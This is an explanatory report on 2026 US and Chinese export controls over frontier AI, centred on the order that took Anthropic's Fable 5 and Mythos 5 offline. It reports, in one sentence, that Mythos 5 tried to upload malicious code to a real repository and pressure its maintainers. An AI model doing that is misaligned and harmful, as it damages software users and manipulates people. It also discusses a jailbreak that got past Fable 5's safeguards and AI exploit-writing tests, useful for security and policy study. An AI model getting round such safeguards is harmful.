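# National-security limits on frontier AI and the case for shared international rules

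## Why governments treat frontier AI as both a security asset and a shared risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. They write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. During 2026 governments began to treat them less like commercial software and more like strategic national assets. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes this change as the crossing of a threshold. A state with the best model can use it to defend its own networks and to break into other people's, so it has reason to keep the model from rivals. It also faces the consequences of what anyone else in the world does with an equally capable model.

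Officials often cite national security and shared risk together. When China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, its spokesperson warned that malicious groups who acquired the technology could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity", according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. The threat to national security is a reason to keep models inside the country, but the threat to humanity is harder for one country to address alone.

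### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A government's options for dealing with a model depend a good deal on where that file is stored.

With a hosted model, the file stays on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests to it over the internet. Every request passes through a machine that the company controls, so the company can refuse requests from one user, one country or everyone. On 12 June 2026, after a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company switched both off for every customer the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Hosting also lets a company restrict particular kinds of requests. Anthropic runs separate programs alongside one of those models, Fable 5, that look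 for requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish such models. Neither the developer nor its government can shut down or recall a copy on somebody else's computer, though they can withhold the next version.

China's October draft would similarly restrict the export of weights and source code for models above certain thresholds, but not technology that is already public, as The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft also exempts access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing would therefore control the transfer of model files, which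 nobody can reverse, while exempting access that a company can cut off later.

Even hosted access is only partly reversible. A user who loses access still has the software the model wrote and knows about the flaws it found. Rival developers can also collect a hosted model's answers and use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude.

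### How one skill serves repair and attack

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both protective and harmful ends. The clearest example for frontier models is the ability to find software flaws. Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and a working method of abusing it an exploit. Finding a vulnerability takes the same work whether the person searching is a defender who wants to repair it or an attacker who wants to use it.

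Defenders and attackers both search for software flaws, and both can use the report an AI model writes when it finds one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic tested the model. They put a program and its source code in a sealed computing environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a demonstration exploit. The program's maintainers want the demonstration because it proves the flaw is real, and an attacker would want the same report. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash machines remotely.

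Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for this. They attribute the skill to general improvement in coding, reasoning and working unaided, and report that the same improvements help equally with repairing a flaw and exploiting it. If they are right, a government can't ban the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. It has to restrict who gets the model or rely on filters that estimate a request's purpose, which sometimes block legitimate requests and allow harmful ones.

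*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) points out that a security patch shows where the flaw was. This can help an attacker target machines whose owners haven't yet installed it.

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is identifiable. By October 2026, several researchers, all using AI, had worked out an exploit against it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*. PHP's maintainers issued fixes on 21 October, and the internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws across its network. Finding the flaws did not take rare expertise. The engineer Dan Lorenc, in a statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *The Hackening*, says his team had heard only that something was coming in PHP, and found the same problem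 that night with a frontier model and a basic one-line request. Thezvi adds that Amazon reported attacks as early as 17 October, four days before disclosure. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline.

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that officials had publicly tied only one recent outage to AI, although many people blamed AI for a run of outages that hit US air travel, Microsoft's email and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November. The outage tied to AI affected an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. The agency caused it by patching a flaw that researchers had found with AI, and no attacker was involved.

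Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the end. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, though they say attackers could have the advantage for a while. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it fails. Fuzzers worried people at first but are now a standard defensive tool. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is less hopeful. The Center for AI Safety quotes him as no longer believing that anyone can "just patch all the bugs". The disagreement matters for policy because holding a model back for some months is much more useful if defenders can use that time to catch up.

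### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The model in those tests was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits, particularly at joining partial exploits into a complete attack, as one of the main reasons. In one comparison, Anthropic's researchers gave models a set of since-repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

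Those are a company's figures about its own product. The best outside check comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

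By May the institute had tested a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck. Perhaps more important for governments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result from a month earlier.

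Both simulations were easier than real targets because the model started with access to the network, faced no human defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners in the first group, which got access in April along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them used a hosted version of the model, either through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded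 the project to more than 15 countries by adding about 150 organisations, many of which work in power, water, health care and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

The US government saw Mythos Preview as a danger but also wanted to use it. On the day the model was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to warn them about it (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Within ten days officials were negotiating to use it in federal agencies, even though the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April the NSA was using it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).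 At about the same time, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Policymakers from other countries, in Washington in April for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, had far more questions about the model than answers, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

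Press accounts sometimes run Mythos Preview together with two models that Anthropic released two months later.

| Model | Announced | What it is | Who could use it at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | The first model of this strength from Anthropic | Project Glasswing partners |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | An upgrade to Mythos Preview, with cyber safeguards lifted | Project Glasswing partners |
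| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards on | The general public |

The June order applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AISI's results above come from Mythos Preview, so they don't measure what a member of the public could do with Fable 5 while its safeguards were working.

### What one government can and cannot do alone

Economists distinguish public goods from club goods. A public good is a benefit that no one can withhold from others and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a lower risk of a global accident. A club good is a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Access to Mythos Preview was a club good. The OpenBSD fix was closer to a public good, because anyone who runs the system can install it, including in countries with no Glasswing partner. A club can therefore produce public benefits, but it does not always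 do so. A bank that scans its own private software mostly helps itself and its customers, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In April, over 99% of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found were still unpatched.

Governments also have several instruments to choose from. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, and a state can impose one on its own. International consultation means talking with other states before or after a decisive step with a frontier model, and it does not have to give them a veto. If states reach an agreement, verification is how each checks that the others keep it.

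A government can close a hosted model to foreigners within hours, but it has much less power over what happens next. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Misuse crosses borders easily. The Center for AI Safety notes in its newsletter that Microsoft reported in October a hacker using an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations around the world. Accidents can also cross borders, even without a hostile user. The same newsletter describes an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious code to a real software repository and to pressure the human maintainers into accepting it.

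The question, then, is how far a state should keep a frontier model to itself when it can't keep the consequences of such models out. In a commentary on the June order, *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the decision about who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into national security, and calls for shared benchmarks on who gets access, how and when. Governments and their advisers have taken four broad positions:

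- Under national control, the state where a developer builds the model decides who may use it, and relies on its lead over rivals for protection.
- Under shared access among allies, that state admits trusted partners abroad, so that they can defend themselves and help with testing while rivals stay outside.
- Under rules agreed by all states, rivals accept the same limits and duties, because a danger that crosses borders can start in any country that stays out.
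- Under open access with national self-reliance, developers publish their weights and each country builds the capacity to run and adapt them, so that no foreign government can switch off what it depends on.

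## The June 2026 order that barred foreign users from two AI models

The US order of 12 June 2026 placed national controls on a model that the public was already using. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Lutnick then withdrew the order in return for commitments, and a customer's lawsuit against the order ended without a ruling.

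The public record is patchy. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned at the time that almost all the evidence was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in how the affair was seen. Some of the best-known details still come from only one side.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It did not claim that the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, were unbreakable. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief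 first test.

According to people close to Anthropic, US officials knew the release was coming. One told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another made a stronger claim, reported in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

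Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, partly because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year and partly because of who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

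A finding by Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, prompted the order. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this account. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Sources told Axios that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

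Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was.

Later accounts sometimes misplace the 90-minute deadline. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm that later represented the suing customer, treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. According to the Anthropic source, the deadline came from the phone call and would have expired at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the order arrived. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the order, but their account of the warning also relies on a source on Anthropic's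 side.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

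### Eighteen days offline

Negotiations began almost at once. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press reports that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due to attend the G7 summit in France that week, where leaders were also discussing access for trusted partners.

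Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. In a second letter, he dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies.

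Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with its cyber safeguards lifted came back before the version with them on. That sequence makes sense if the government trusted a list of named customers more than a filter on a model open to the public, but it looks odd if the safeguards were the problem.

On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending the licence requirement, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the approval of 26 June and was still coordinating with the government about access for the wider group of Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

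### What Anthropic agreed to

In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's summary, the company would proactively look for and address security risks, help officials develop standards and procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to those officials. Commerce kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

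Anthropic published a longer list of its own on the same day:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, designated government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic assigns technical staff to work beside the government's testers.
- When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic investigates quickly, notifies the government, and hands over the new safeguards for independent testing. The government also sees its threat reports before publication.
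- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research with the government and provides computing power for government testing.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The company describes this list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. That makes it hard to know which items Commerce could treat as a broken promise, and the full terms are not public.

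Anthropic also trained a new classifier, one of the separate programs that screen requests to Fable 5, to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had formerly led its AI policy, gave the administration's account on X. He said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). He said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David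 Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An unnamed senior official was harsher and blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

| | The administration | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the bypass opened up | Dangerous cyber abilities; Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Routine defensive work that the safeguards block only as a precaution |
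| Whether other models could do the same | No other model passed the bar that Mythos had set, an official told Axios | Many weaker models found the same flaws |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | Officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details, a source said |
| What should have followed | An immediate fix or a pause | A response in proportion to the severity of the jailbreak |

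Neither Anthropic nor the government denies that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, or that Anthropic left the model running when officials first asked it to stop. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon, even if the officials on the phone did not explain their reasons.

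Anthropic's account also changed a little. On the night of the shutdown, it said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known. Its post of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Exploit code is a more serious thing for a safeguard to let through, although Anthropic says all eight other models it tried could write the same code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that no US licence covers.

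Few outsiders have been able to check. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. Her opinion carries a lot of weight because she read the report, though Anthropic chose her to read it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

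Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, tried both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on the day Commerce acted. But this is Anthropic's account of their view, published as part of a settlement.

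Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak produced with what anyone could get elsewhere. The administration seems to have looked at the model behind the safeguards. If only those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, a flaw in them was worrying even though the first outputs it allowed were trivial. Anthropic's answer is that its classifiers are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small jailbreak unlocks only requests of that kind. That is plausible, and the published evidence supports Anthropic's position on this particular jailbreak. It doesn't settle whether a more determined attacker could have got through, and the British test before launch gave some reason to worry about that.

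Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. No such agreed scale existed in June, so officials and Anthropic had no common way to decide whether the finding justified a shutdown.

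### The legal route

US export law rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations under it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether a sale needs a licence. Fable 5 was not on any such list. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced models, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

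Commerce used an "is informed" letter instead. In such a letter, BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule or a comment period. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a statutory provision, 50 USC 4817, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An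 export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used that power before.

Lutnick's stated worry was therefore diversion to foreign military intelligence, while the public argument was about a jailbreak. The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would have more use for Fable 5 if it could bypass the safeguards. But an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the order placed no legal limit on him. Lutnick's letter gave no facts connecting the jailbreak to any foreign service. Hoefer mentions reporting that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That claim has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

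Under the deemed-export rule (15 CFR 734.13), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a colleague who is a citizen of India, the law treats that as an export to India. Lutnick's order expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

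### Why blocking foreign addresses was not enough

An online service can usually identify the country a request comes from by its internet address. If Lutnick had barred only use from abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign addresses that evening and kept both models running in the United States. A minority of people would have evaded the block by routing their traffic through an American computer.

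An internet address does not show a user's citizenship. Anthropic cannot tell a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Seattle from the American at the next desk, and both may be using their employer's account. Anthropic would also have needed to know which noncitizens were lawful permanent residents, because the rules do not count them as foreign persons. It would have had to collect and check documents from users of a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and from the staff of its business customers. The order gave it no grace period and carried criminal penalties.

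Rozenshtein observes that a control on the weights could also lock out some of the researchers inside the company who are needed to fix the problem.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick largely avoided the problem of sorting users by nationality by approving organisations. A developer can tell whether a request comes from an approved organisation's account, and the exemption covered that organisation's foreign employees, so nobody had to check their nationality. Such a list works for a hundred or so institutions but does not help members of the public, who belong to none of them.

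### Is using a hosted model an export?

Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders. A hosted model, however, stays in the United States while people elsewhere use it, so Commerce has to identify something that crosses the border to apply the law.

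The weights are the easiest candidate because they are the technology itself, and sending them abroad would look like any other export of a controlled file. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would apply to hardly anyone except the foreign employees who handle the file.

Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that an answer which helps someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. An advantage of this theory is that the answer is actually sent to the user. But the theory cannot by itself justify cutting off someone who wants help with a contract. To do that, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters are too weak to block the dangerous answers, so the legal question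 again depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The theory also fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, restricted the models themselves without identifying particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build.

That leaves access, which is what the order restricted, and BIS's own past positions count against its authority to do so. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the BIS website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over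 remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, though, so the older opinions are probably stronger evidence.

The government's best reply is that if a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation, then access might be a slow way of handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from the same regulations. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though an expert can, with effort, work back from object code to source code. If sharing object code does not count as releasing the source code that could be extracted from it, it is hard to see why letting someone chat with a model should count as releasing the technology that could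 be distilled from it.

Another objection is that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, which might include a model released to the general public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order also raises free-speech questions, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and called the order "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

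### A worldwide rule built on a list of countries

The regulation on military intelligence applies only to specified countries. Lutnick cited it as the basis for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, such as a hospital in Norway or a student from Japan.

The argument for such a broad rule is that controls limited to the listed countries can be evaded. A buyer in a friendly country can pass an item on, or an intelligence service can set up a company there. The suspicion about the Korean telecommunications firm was roughly of this kind. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises exporters, accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But it calls using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose, "without precedent".

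The statute on emerging technologies may be broad enough to fill the gap, since an emerging technology can be dangerous in anyone's hands, but lawmakers read it as imposing procedural duties that the "is informed" regulation avoids. Commerce seems to have wanted the regulation's speed and the statute's breadth, but citing the two in one letter is unlikely to provide both.

### The missing interagency review

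On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House put twelve questions to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood section 4817 to require before the department treats something as an emerging technology, and if not, on what basis it had bypassed that process. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

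Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Kessler may well be right about "is informed" letters in general, but that doesn't obviously answer the lawmakers' question about the duties attached to the emerging-technology power, which Lutnick had also cited. If Commerce relied on the military-intelligence regulation alone, Kessler's answer is good, but then only a list of countries supports the order's worldwide reach.

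Kessler also denied that Jassy's intervention had caused the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. The Post's report that the National Security Agency already wanted controls gives his account some support. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers rated the safeguards highly.

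Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to block releases. On 12 June it said the government should be able to block unsafe ones through a process set out in statute, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary pre-release review.

### The lawsuit and where the law stands

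An Anthropic customer, not Anthropic itself, brought the lawsuit that tested the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, a category that Congress has shielded from some sanctions powers.

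A week later the government withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case once access was back, so the court never decided it. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Commerce's argument that using a hosted model is an export therefore remains unresolved. The legal commentary leans against it, but a developer that receives another such letter would immediately face the same criminal penalties, long before a judge could hear the case. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who stay outside the review are now aware of the "tools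 at our disposal" for restricting their models.

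## The case for national control

Many objections to the June 2026 order were about procedure. People can accept these objections and still think a government should have the power Lutnick used. On this view, a government should decide which foreigners may use frontier models built in its country. The view has supporters in both American parties, and the Chinese government has been working out similar powers over Chinese models since the summer of 2026.

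### Denial and lead time

Lutnick's letter cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Intelligence services look for flaws in other countries' software, and a model that finds flaws and writes exploits would let them attack more targets with the same number of specialists. Chinese officials also fear that Washington could use Mythos to find vulnerabilities and target Chinese interests, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays a Reuters report. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has argued that China should develop its own equivalent. A government can follow this reasoning without assuming hostile intent, because it only has to believe that a rival could use the model against it.

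Supporters of national control doubt that a government could admit foreigners for harmless work only, because access tends to spread beyond its intended users. A company can buy through a subsidiary in a third country, and a rival developer can train its own model on the original model's answers. Supporters can point to advanced chips, which the United States has tried for years to keep from China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes how some chips sold legally abroad later ended up in China, and how Chinese firms rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Copying is a bigger problem with models than with chips, because a smuggler has to move every chip, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only one copy to run the model on as many machines as they have.

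Supporters also argue that when someone attacks a country's hospitals or banks, only its own government answers to its citizens. That government can also act quickly. Anthropic's models were offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, whereas rival states can take years to negotiate a treaty. Even ordinary legislation is slow. A bill on foreign access to American computing passed the House of Representatives by a huge majority in January 2026 and was still waiting for a Senate vote ten months later.

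Denying a rival access to a frontier model can be useful even if it only delays the rival. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Suppose defenders need ten months to repair the flaws a new model can find. A rival that can use the model from the first day has ten months to attack the remaining flaws, while one that has to wait seven months for its own model has three. The ten-month figure is only an illustration, but the value of a lead depends on how much repair work defenders do during it, because the rival will find any flaws they leave once it has its own model.

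A common objection is that keeping technology from China pushes it to build its own. Discussing chips in December 2025, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, answered that the United States can't dissuade China from trying to end its reliance on American technology, and can only choose whether to make that effort "fast and convenient", according to Asia Financial's *US Lawmakers Move to Block Trump Easing China Chip Curbs*.

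That is a good answer if Beijing has already made up its mind, and its spending on domestic chips suggests that it has. But the argument is weaker for models, because a lead in models is probably shorter than a lead in chips, so a government gains less time by protecting it. Only a few companies can build the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, while OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's test results within about a month.

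### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set out national control in a published regulation, the AI Diffusion rule. The rule restricted exports of chips and of the weights of large closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. A model counted as large if its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

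This approach has practical advantages over a letter to one company. A developer knows how much computation it plans to use, so it can tell before training begins whether it will need a licence. Officials don't have to test the model or argue about a jailbreak. The rule also applied to the model file, which avoided the question of whether using a hosted model is an export.

However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount of it can differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws. A better training method can also produce a dangerous model below the computation threshold.

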